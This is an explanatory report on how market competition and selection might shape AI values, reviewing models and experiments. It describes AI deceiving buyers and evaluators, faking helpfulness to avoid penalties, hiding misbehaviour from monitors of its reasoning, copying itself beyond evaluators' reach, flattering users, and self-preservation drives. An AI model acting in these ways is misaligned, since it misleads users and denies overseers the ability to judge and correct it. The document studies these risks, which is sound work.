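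Rewards for AI systems might become too small to encourage helping as more systems help. Suppose there are 1,000 instances, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent, and people judge correctly whether an instance helps 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the budget for rewards equals the normal growth of 50 instances. When few instances help, the rewards are large enough to make helping worthwhile. If all 1,000 helped, people would divide the budget among the 900 they judged helpful, and each would gain less than 6 percent, which is less than it gave up. Ignoring failures, the population would settle at about 375 helpful instances. To get the rest to help, people would need a budget that grew with the number of helpful instances.

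### Repairs as insurance

Lo and Zhao's most original result concerns helping that costs more than people pay for it. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, software and often data centres, so a single fault can stop all of them. In Lo and Zhao's model, such a failure happens with probability *p* in each cycle, and an instance survives it only if somebody restores it. If people prefer to restore helpful instances, helping works like insurance, because it slightly slows growth in normal times but makes an instance more likely to be restored after a failure.

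The simplest case has perfect judges and AIs that can't restore themselves. If a share *f* of a lineage's instances helps, the lineage grows by 1 − *cf* times the normal amount in an ordinary cycle, and only the share *f* recovers after a failure. Because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, the lineage that does best in the long run is the one with the highest value of

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

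A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, where *f* is the fraction of instances that help, *p* is the probability of a failure in each cycle, and *c* is the cost of helping. With a failure probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.1, selection favours a lineage in which 20 percent of instances help. Over fifty cycles with one failure, that lineage ends up thirteen times as large as one in which every instance helps. A lineage in which none help dies out when the failure occurs.

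Judges who make mistakes restore some self-directed instances, which then get protection without paying for it. AIs that can restore themselves also have less need of people. If *a* is a lineage's own capacity for repair as a fraction of people's, the share that selection favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/*r*

or zero if this comes out negative, and one if it comes out above one. Keeping the same failure probability and cost gives these shares of helpful instances:

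| Accuracy of people's judgement | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | Self-repair at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is no helping at 85 percent accuracy, a level that would be respectable in many human judgements. Modest rewards in normal times make much more difference. With 90 percent accuracy and no self-repair, a reward worth 5 percent of normal growth raises the helpful share from about 8 to 21 percent, and one worth 10 percent raises it to 89 percent.

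The insurance also works only if copies of the same model behave differently from one another, with some helping while others don't. Real copies often behave alike, which makes the 20 percent share a fragile result. Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case where every copy in a lineage does the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. At the same failure probability and cost, with no rewards, it favours helpfulness only if people's judgments are more than about 99.4 percent accurate.

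### How the advantage wears away

A lineage could spend its growth on its own backups instead of on helping people. With 90 percent accuracy and a cost of 0.1, each unit of growth spent on helping yields eight units of extra repair, measured relative to what people provide to each instance they restore. If a unit spent on backups yields more than that, the lineage's best strategy is to stop helping altogether. It switches abruptly from spending about 0.8 percent of its normal growth on people to spending the same amount on backups.

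Even without better backups, a growing AI population can weaken the incentive to help people. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, each instance gets less of it as the population grows. If a lineage can repair itself at 0.5 percent of human capacity, then with 90 percent accuracy selection favours helping in about 7 percent of instances. Once the AI population has grown thirteenfold, the lineage's own capacity equals more than 6 percent of the human repair available to each instance, and selection no longer favours helping in any of them. Lo and Zhao show that this loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human repairs. Otherwise, failures may repeatedly cut the population back, and helping can return.

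People may also stop judging. Judging takes time and money, while the benefits of helpful AI reach everyone, including those who reward systems at random. Suppose careful people judge with 90 percent accuracy and the rest guess. At the same failure probability and cost, selection favours any helping only if at least about 89 percent of people are careful, even if the AIs can't repair themselves. Below that level, an individual who judges carefully spends time and money and changes nothing. Above it, careful judging can last only if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit.

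Lo and Zhao treat careful judging as an inherited trait whose survival depends on natural selection among humans. Human generations are much too long for this to describe the next few decades realistically, but the same incentive works faster on businesses. A shop that pays for careful tests of its sales agent bears the whole cost, while other shops can read the results for free. Unlike the individuals in the model, businesses can remedy this by paying a common inspector, as banks and insurers do in other industries.

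### Whether some help is enough

Selection could favour some helping and still leave people worse off than they can bear. Lo and Zhao add an equation in which helpful instances raise the growth of the human population, self-directed instances lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI's influence grows without limit, people need the helpful share to be at least

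*harm* / (*benefit* + *harm*)

where the two quantities are the effects of one self-directed instance and one helpful instance. If these are equal, half of all instances must help. The 20 percent share in the best case of the table suffices only if a helpful instance does at least four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm. At 8 percent, the ratio has to be almost twelve to one. The requirement is looser if AI's influence levels off, because ordinary human population growth can then make up for some of the harm.

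If the helpful share stays below this level and the AIs can outgrow people without human repairs, the human population in the model eventually dies out. People can't die out in the model if the AIs can't repair themselves, because a smaller human population makes fewer repairs, so failures shrink the AI population and the harm falls. This is the part of Butler's guess that holds up best, although the AIs' dependence on repairs protects people from extinction rather than from harm.

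Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated AIs that can partly repair themselves alongside people whose capacity for repair grows with their numbers. In two runs with identical starting points, people flourished when there were five AI failures in the first human generation and headed for extinction when there was only one. The extra failures slowed the AIs while people built up the repair capacity that made helping them worthwhile. In 52 percent of 1,000 runs, the share of helpful AIs passed the required level within ten human generations.

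Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values for the unknown quantities, with no rewards and no self-repair. The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4 percent of them. A reward worth 20 percent of normal growth raised this to 36.4 percent. They warn that nobody has measured these quantities and that the percentages aren't the odds of human survival. The required share also depends on how harmful a self-directed instance is. If most such instances only used some electricity, a few helpful ones could be enough.

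### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People need not rely on rewards, since they can also restrict systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes a fraction of an instance's growth whenever evaluators classify it as self-directed. The evaluators make mistakes at a rate *ε*, so they sometimes punish helpful instances. An instance can also pay to look helpful without being helpful, or to copy itself somewhere the evaluators can't reach. Write *d* for the cost of whichever of these is cheaper. Real helpfulness grows fastest only if the penalty is above

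*c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*)

and below

(*d* − *c*)/(*ε*(1 − *c*))

Suppose helping reduces an AI instance's growth by 10 percent, faking help reduces it by 15 percent, and evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time. Competition then favours helpful instances only if the penalty for being judged unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 percent. With a 90 percent penalty, a helpful instance keeps on average only 81.9 percent of normal growth, because evaluators sometimes punish it by mistake, while a faker keeps 85 percent.

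Better evaluation removes this upper limit. If the error rate falls to 5 percent, even a complete ban on growth for systems that fail doesn't make faking worthwhile. If it rises to 30 percent, no penalty works, because the lower limit is then above the upper one. Penalties also fail if faking takes fewer resources than helping, unless evaluators can detect the faking. Lo and Zhao cite experiments in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

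Control also requires people who can manage without AI, since nobody can credibly threaten to shut off a system they can't do without. Lo and Zhao treat this independence as insurance against AI failures. Reliable AI therefore weakens people's ability to punish it, because selection favours independence in fewer of them. If a serious failure happens in one human generation in ten, and staying independent reduces normal growth by 30 percent, selection favours independence in only a third of people. In the model, this cuts the strongest penalty they can impose to a third of its maximum.

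If people later lose or give up control, the share of helpful behaviour drifts toward the level that the remaining rewards and repairs favour. In simulations with fifty AI cycles per human generation, at least 87 percent of behaviour was still helpful on average during the first generation after control ended, although the long-run shares were between 20 and 48 percent. The populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those shares, so people who checked after twenty years might wrongly conclude that helpfulness was secure. The drift can be much faster if people repair systems at random. If always-helpful AIs then had a 5 percent disadvantage in each cycle, their ratio to self-directed AIs would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value in a single human generation.

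### Values that others can see

Systems benefit from faking because evaluators can't observe what they aim at. Economists have studied how preferences, their word for what this report calls values, evolve when others can see them. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) traces this literature to Robert Frank and to a 1992 publication by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. In these models, individuals inherit preferences, which determine their choices, and the resulting material payoffs determine how many offspring they leave.

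A preference that puts its holder at a disadvantage can still spread if it changes how others behave. Suppose one agent proposes how to split a sum of money and a second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, both get nothing. An agent that wants only money will accept a penny, so a proposer who knows this will offer a penny. An agent known to resent unfair offers will receive better ones. Güth (1995) argues similarly in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* that a disposition to return harm for harm can spread, even though retaliating can't undo the damage.

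*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) analyses how much it matters whether players can see each other's preferences. In a game where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but two cheats do worse than two cooperators, mutual cheating is stable if preferences are hidden. If players can see each other's preferences, mutual cheating can't last, because a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players don't waste gains they could have had together.

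This outcome is efficient only for the players. Two sales agents that could read each other's aims might agree to keep prices high, which would benefit them at their customers' expense. Making AI systems transparent to one another could therefore help them cooperate against people, as Yudkowsky feared. People would benefit from this transparency if they were also players and could respond to what they saw.

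When preferences are only partly visible, the outcome depends on how much each signal reveals. Dekel and colleagues found that even rare signals can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium if they fully reveal an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that signals which reveal almost nothing leave every such equilibrium stable, however often players receive them. If this carries over to AI, occasional audits that expose a system's aims could do more than constant monitoring that reveals almost nothing about them.

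When people can see each other's preferences, a reputation for aggression can spread as well as one for fairness, because either can make others give way. Alger gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake, where each person's effort reduces the other's catch. Two people who care only about their own payoff each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful person, who also likes the other to earn less, fishes harder. The other person expects this and cuts back to about 3.87, so the spiteful one earns slightly more than 16 and the other about 15. A few spiteful people can therefore invade a population of payoff-maximisers, but when two of them meet, each earns only about 14.8.

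Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found a way for concern for others to survive even when preferences are hidden. It requires that individuals with the same preferences meet more often than chance would bring them together. In the working-paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure this with an *index of assortativity*, *σ*. It is the probability that an individual with a rare preference meets another who has it, minus the probability that anyone else does. If *π*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from choosing *x* when the other player chooses *y*, the preference that resists invasion puts the following value on choosing *x*:

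(1 − *σ*) *π*(*x*, *y*) + *σπ*(*x*, *x*)

The first term is the individual's own payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if the other player made the same choice. An individual with this preference is partly selfish and partly guided by the question "what if everyone did that?" When partners meet at random, *σ* is zero and the individual is purely selfish.

If helping takes *c* from the helper and gives the partner *b*, it changes this value by −(1 − *σ*)*c* + *σ*(*b* − *c*), or *σb* − *c*. The individual therefore helps if *σb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule again with assortativity in place of relatedness. Lo and Zhao's targeting coefficient is also a difference between two probabilities, the probability of being rewarded for helping minus the probability of being rewarded for not helping. In all three cases, help spreads when its benefits go to helpers more often than to others.

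For AI, assortativity raises the same problem as kinship. Copies of one model probably meet one another often, for example when a company uses them on the same project, which gives them no reason to treat people well. People could create a similar effect for themselves by dealing only with systems that have a good record, but this again depends on how accurately they judge the systems.

### How well does the model fit real AI systems?

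Lo and Zhao disclose that they used AI models to derive several of their results. The central formula is easy to check by hand, so the larger doubts are about their assumptions. In the model, helping people always slows growth before rewards are counted. But people pay directly for much of the help AI systems provide, so a coding assistant that writes better code grows faster. Boudry and Friederich rely on this point when they compare AI with domestic animals. Lo and Zhao's analysis applies to help that nobody would otherwise pay for, such as declining a profitable but harmful task, and is probably too pessimistic about other kinds of help.

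The model may also make failures too severe. In it, an instance that fails is gone unless someone restores it. A real outage usually ends when engineers fix the shared software, which brings back helpful and unhelpful copies together. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that would let them estimate *p*. If people never choose which copies to restore, the insurance disappears and only rewards in normal times can favour helping. A developer might instead choose which whole model to bring back, which is closer to the case where every copy behaves alike.

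The most important assumption is that people's judgement is never worse than a coin toss. Lo and Zhao allow *s* to range from one half to one, so rewards can be random but can't systematically go to the wrong systems. The shops that buy sales agents break this assumption. They buy more copies of Closer than of Candour because Closer sells more, even though it serves shoppers worse. For the shoppers, *r* is negative, and larger rewards make matters worse. The same thing can happen when users give higher ratings to an assistant that flatters them.

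Companies could check for this with the records needed to apply the Price equation, if independent testers scored each agent on how well it serves everyone it affects, including people who don't pay. If agents with better scores got no more computing power than the others, the first priority would be to change who pays for AI systems or what buyers know about them.

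## What happens when language models compete?

Equations and comparisons with animals can only partly predict how AI systems will behave in a market. Since 2024, researchers have also run contests between agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agents compete for money, customers or contracts, and the researchers record which behaviour spreads. In several of these experiments, the agents differ only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task, so copying an agent means copying a few sentences of text.

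### Ten generations of giving

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran one of the early experiments. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource and met in changing pairs for twelve rounds. In each pair, one agent could give away some of its units, and the other received twice as many. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but any single agent does better by keeping its units. Agents could see how their partners had recently behaved, so a stingy agent could get a bad reputation. After each generation, the six richest agents survived and six new ones joined them. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

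In experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate over ten generations and scored much higher than agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn beat agents built on GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish one another, only the Claude agents gained from it. The GPT-4o agents grew more distrustful over time. All three models are now old, so we can learn little about current ones from the ranking. The more interesting result is that the Claude agents came to trust one another under the same survival rule that made the GPT-4o agents more suspicious.

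However, selection may not have caused these changes. A model that reads six strategies and writes a new one might tend to make it more generous, or more suspicious, whichever six had survived. In the Price equation, this effect belongs to the transmission term. To separate it from selection, researchers need a *neutral control*, a version of the experiment in which chance decides who survives. Vallinder and Hughes didn't have one. Their agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

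### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, dealt with both problems. They ran 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated market for 25 rounds. In each round every agent attempted the same calculation, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents knew nothing about the market, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't scheme.

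Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place. The researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" for the new agent.

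To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the market that fined errors, or write no more than 100 tokens in the market that charged for them. At the start, agents were right 37 percent of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so a typical agent in either market would go bankrupt within five rounds.

By the last round, accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 percent in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, it had fallen from 37 to 10 percent, and the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160. These are averages over ten runs of each market, and every run of the first market ended with higher accuracy than any run of the second. The surviving prompts help explain the difference. Those in the first market contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the second included "You are a silent calculator".

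In each round of the neutral control, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it was half as large as the rise in the market that fined errors. Claude may tend to make prompts more careful when rewriting them. Without the control, the researchers could easily have credited selection with the whole improvement in the market with fines.

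Selection did matter, since 94 percent was significantly higher than 67 percent. The control may also exaggerate how much rewriting contributed in that market, because it replaced two agents per round while bankruptcy replaced only 0.74 on average. In the market that charged for tokens, selection apparently worked against the rewriting and still lowered accuracy to 10 percent. In eight of the ten runs there, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

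### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed even though the agents weren't penalized for it. Accuracy and length are *correlated traits*, which means that they tend to change together because they share an underlying cause. Language models get more sums right when they write out the steps, so selection for short answers removed the steps and, as a result, most of the correct answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens written and accuracy was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.78 among agents in the neutral control alone, so selection hadn't created the correlation.

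In the Price equation, the selection term for accuracy can be strongly negative even if accuracy itself has no effect on fitness, as long as accurate agents also write more and writing more lowers fitness. A company therefore can't protect a value just by making sure no one pays to remove it. Candid sales agents, for example, might write longer answers because they explain a product's drawbacks. A shop that kept choosing the agent that was cheapest to run would then lose candour, even if it had nothing against candid answers.

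The collapse also depended on a customer who pays for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that useless agents are less likely to succeed where buyers check the work, but point out that buyers in some fields can't or don't. They used one model and one kind of task, and after a pilot they adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts. They haven't yet tried a market that charges for both errors and tokens, which would be closer to what most businesses face.

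The silent calculators fit Hendrycks's definition of selfishness, since they spread to their customers' detriment without wanting anything. But researchers wrote the rule that made them spread, and a different rule produced careful mathematicians from the same starting prompt.

### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win, which changes their weights and is harder to undo than a change of prompt. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about real news articles, under instructions to stay truthful.

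For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities who chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. Afterwards they had the trained model compete against the original on material neither had seen in training, and GPT-4o checked the texts for false or harmful claims.

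These results are for training with text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of its contests against the original.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Texts with false claims before | Texts with false claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
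| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A post about a bombing in Pakistan put the death toll at 80, when the article said at least 78.

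El and Zou's summary makes the tradeoff look worse than their table does because it reports relative increases. Its 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The summary also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise from Qwen.

Winning and lying didn't always increase together, either. Qwen hardly improved at selling, yet it misrepresented products more often. Llama became more popular on social media while publishing fewer falsehoods. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of personality. The trained models still won more contests, and misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 percent on average. But disinformation in elections was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour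 fell slightly. So in these experiments, the effect of competition on misbehaviour depended a good deal on the audience.

The gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants compared pitches by the trained Llama with those by the original and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, almost exactly the simulated figure. But the participants never had to buy or use the product. A buyer who finds that the watch case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

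### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 invented scenarios. Each has private information about its real skills, costs and timetable, while the client, played by GPT-4o, receives only the bidders' claims. A second copy of GPT-4o has the private facts and counts the false claims. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions once.

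Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the models won 2 to 10 percent of contracts before the rewrite and 20 to 48 percent after it. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose for every model, from an average of 48 to 63 percent.

Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception, but the agents already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before any rewrite. The rewrite made them deceive more often within a session and, above all, more successfully. The low success rates at the start are odd for a contest with two bidders, and suggest that the learning agent was usually the weaker one. A weak bidder who tells the truth ought to lose, so the experiment shows how tempting it is for a weak bidder to lie. It is much weaker evidence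 about whether a capable honest firm would lose to a dishonest one.

Some agents received guidance to look for honest ways to win, and they also won often, with Gemini winning every contract. But the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session from the honesty-guided versions of Gemini and Kimi, a Chinese model, compared with fewer than four from agents without guidance. The guided agents also made their false claims in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetoric an honest agent needs to win, but by their own measure the guidance didn't make these agents honest.

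They also tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all of the new contracts after guidance towards deception, while Qwen won only 67 percent, or six of the nine, after guidance towards honesty. A gap of three contracts is weak evidence that deception transfers better in general, but the result makes sense. Any bidder can claim long experience of any kind of work, whereas an honest pitch has to be built on the bidder's actual strengths.

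Ying and colleagues call deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that a rare alternative can't displace it once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised itself once, left no descendants and never belonged to a population. The clients had no way to discover a lie and avoid the liar next time. The same was true in Harris's model of deception, where deception was also advantageous.

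The agents' own notes are more informative, because they are evidence of what the agents were trying to do. When the models could revise freely, Gemini explicitly decided to deceive in 80 percent of its turns and Qwen in 60 percent, so most of the falsehoods were deliberate. In that condition the models also recognised all of their own deceptions when asked. After being guided towards deception, Gemini and Qwen failed to admit to about 30 percent of theirs.

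### Hundreds of users who copy success

Competition can also work through the people who choose agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user picked one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either collectively or selfishly. The models had already written strategies for each instruction and turned them into short computer programs, which played the games.

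In one of the three games, the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all players. A player who contributes gets back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four, and about 0.03 units in a group of 64. In another game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a shared disaster. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows only if they show restraint.

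After four games, each user looks at one other user chosen at random and may switch to that user's model and instruction. Switching is more likely if the other user did better, but the probability always stays between 27 and 73 percent, and it is 50 percent when the two did equally well. Willis and colleagues ran this process for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times for each game and group size. The table shows the averages at the end of these runs. Welfare is 0 percent for the worst total result the players could reach and 100 percent for the best.

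| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups, and nearly everyone ended up worse off than they could have been. Small groups did better partly by chance. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, about one in sixteen groups of four will have only collective players. Such a group does very well, and other users copy its members. The chance that a group of 64 has only collective players is less than one in a billion billion.

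The labels "collective" and "selfish" are only a rough guide to behaviour. Across a wide range of possible opponents in the public goods game, the collective strategies of Claude and GPT cooperated about two thirds of the time, while Gemini's cooperated only 39 percent of the time. In small groups sharing a resource, 41 percent of users ended up with a selfish Gemini, but welfare was still 91 percent, far higher than one would expect from the share of selfish instructions.

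Willis and colleagues present their results as a warning about risks, not a forecast. Their players can't talk, build reputations or identify cheaters, although these are the usual ways people keep such games from collapsing. The simulated users also care only about payoffs. Unlike many ChatGPT users, they have no favourite brand and lose nothing by switching.

### Selecting on a flawed test

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, considers what happens when developers, rather than customers, choose between AIs. Each simulated AI is a set of beliefs, not a language model. Each belief has one score for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it does. AIs that do better on the test leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well on the test but does harm.

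In the simplest version, if test scores are unrelated to real value, the share of beliefs that are deceptive rises from a quarter to about 35 percent, because selection removes beliefs that look bad and deceptive beliefs look good. If the test measures value perfectly, the share is zero. Stronger selection speeds up the change but has little effect on where the population ends up.

A more elaborate version draws beliefs from three clusters, which Eicher labels benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplies 10 percent of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs is about 32 percent. When it supplies half, the final share is 55 percent. The final share counts every belief that tests well and does harm, including some from the neutral cluster. By that definition, more than 10 percent of the beliefs were deceptive at the start, so comparing 10 with 32 overstates the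 increase.

Eicher also tried various remedies. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when evaluators became better at judging, the tests changed over time, and new beliefs could enter the population. The beliefs and scores were invented, but the result suggests that a fixed test only loosely tied to what people want can leave a population with more beliefs that look good but are harmful, even if each AI's beliefs never change.

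### GPT-4o in April and August 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update is the best documented case from a product in wide use, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which made it. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

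Developers train such a model on *reward signals*, scores that training pushes the model to raise. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This looks like a case of correlated traits. People press thumbs-up both for answers that help them and for answers that please them, so training on approval increases both. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a goal of flattering anyone. But the ratings may not be the only cause. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company thought that several changes that each looked beneficial might together have made the model more flattering.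 No one outside OpenAI can separate their effects, because there was no equivalent of Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control.

The company's checks also resembled Eicher's flawed test. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that evaluations before release missed the problem, and that testers looked at tone and style but had not been told to watch for sycophancy. Some testers had doubts, but users' approval in trials outweighed them.

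Users' preferences carried even more weight that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored it because users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user whom GPT-4o had supported through anxiety and depression. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the protest to GPT-5's colder manner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

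These users wanted a particular manner, and enough of them wanted it that OpenAI kept running a model it considered inferior. They weren't asking for the most flattering version, because OpenAI had long since withdrawn the April update. This kind of attachment could protect a good value from competition as easily as a bad one. If shoppers became equally fond of Candour, its makers would find it hard to discontinue.

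### Prompts and behaviour, but seldom values

The experiments provide little evidence about values. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the underlying model never changed, so an agent that had stopped showing its working would presumably start again if it received its founder's prompt. Ying and colleagues' agents also kept the same model throughout. An instruction can give an agent an aim, as Willis and colleagues' experiment assumes, but the agent may follow it only loosely, as Gemini did when it produced rather uncooperative "collective" strategies.

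El and Zou did change the models themselves, which makes their experiment the most relevant to values. But they tested each model on the kind of text they had trained it to write. A model that makes up a detail, such as a silicone watch case, might now aim to please customers even if that means misleading them, or it might have picked up a habit of adding attractive details to sales pitches. To tell which, researchers would need to test it in other situations. They could ask it to write a safety warning that would put buyers off, or to advise someone who has nothing to buy, and see whether it still distorts the truth.

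Most of the populations are also tiny. Vallinder and Hughes had twelve agents, and Pilgrim and colleagues had twenty. As a rule of thumb from population genetics, chance largely hides any advantage smaller than one divided by the population size, which is 5 percent for twenty agents. An advantage of 2 or 3 percent per generation would eventually transform a large market, but these experiments would probably miss it. Willis and colleagues reduce this problem by using 512 users, but their assistants choose from strategies that the models wrote before the first game and never revise.

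Large populations may not be the right comparison for every kind of selection, since only a few companies build the strongest models and each releases a handful a year. Luck could play a large part in which of those models have successors. To study selection among these models, researchers would need several generations of trained models, each descended from the models that won customers in the previous generation. Some models would have to be honest and others equally capable but less scrupulous, and buyers would sometimes have to find out that they had been misled. None of these studies has included all of those conditions.

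## Can agents keep their values and still win?

Candour lost its share of the market because it acted on its values with every customer. Suppose its makers had instead built an agent that wants shops to serve people well over the next century. This patient Candour works out that it can help far more shoppers if its copies win the market first, so for now it sells as hard as Closer does, and its copies multiply as fast. Once no rival can catch up, it starts telling customers about the cheaper item.

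If most agents with long-term aims behaved like this, competition would reward growth without changing their aims. The values that prevailed would depend on which values agents started with and how well they kept them. This is the best argument against the claim that competition determines which values last.

### The same first steps

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro explained why agents with very different goals might behave alike. A machine built to cure malaria and one built to collect stamps can both do more with extra money and computing power, and neither can do anything once it is switched off. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he named four drives that he expected self-improving systems to have: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

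Omohundro meant this as a warning. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes the drives as tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so a harmless goal isn't enough to make a system harmless. He also expected such systems to protect their goals, for the same reason that the hospital scheduling agent turned down its rewrite. Later mathematical work on learning agents showed that this reasoning protects a goal only if the agent foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. Otherwise, the agent might swap its goal for one that is easier to achieve.

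In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013) drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar reasoning. He rejected the idea that the future will slide towards cut-throat competition without empathy. He argued that if one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself, the first has no reason to stand by while the second spreads. She will also gather resources, or organise others to stop him.

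History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gave two reasons. Animals act on appetites that happen to spread their genes rather than planning backwards from distant goals, so evolution has had few far-sighted altruists to select. People also can't copy their values reliably. Children grow up with values of their own, and a foundation meant to last for centuries has to hire staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the society they come from. Software could both plan for distant goals and copy its values reliably.

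Christiano thought competition would then favour patience. The most influential people in a thousand years would be those who had cared today about what happens that far ahead, and preferences about one's own next few decades would mostly die out. He expected the remaining mixture of human values to be fairly good. By his own standards, a future run on that mixture might be ten times worse than one run on his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

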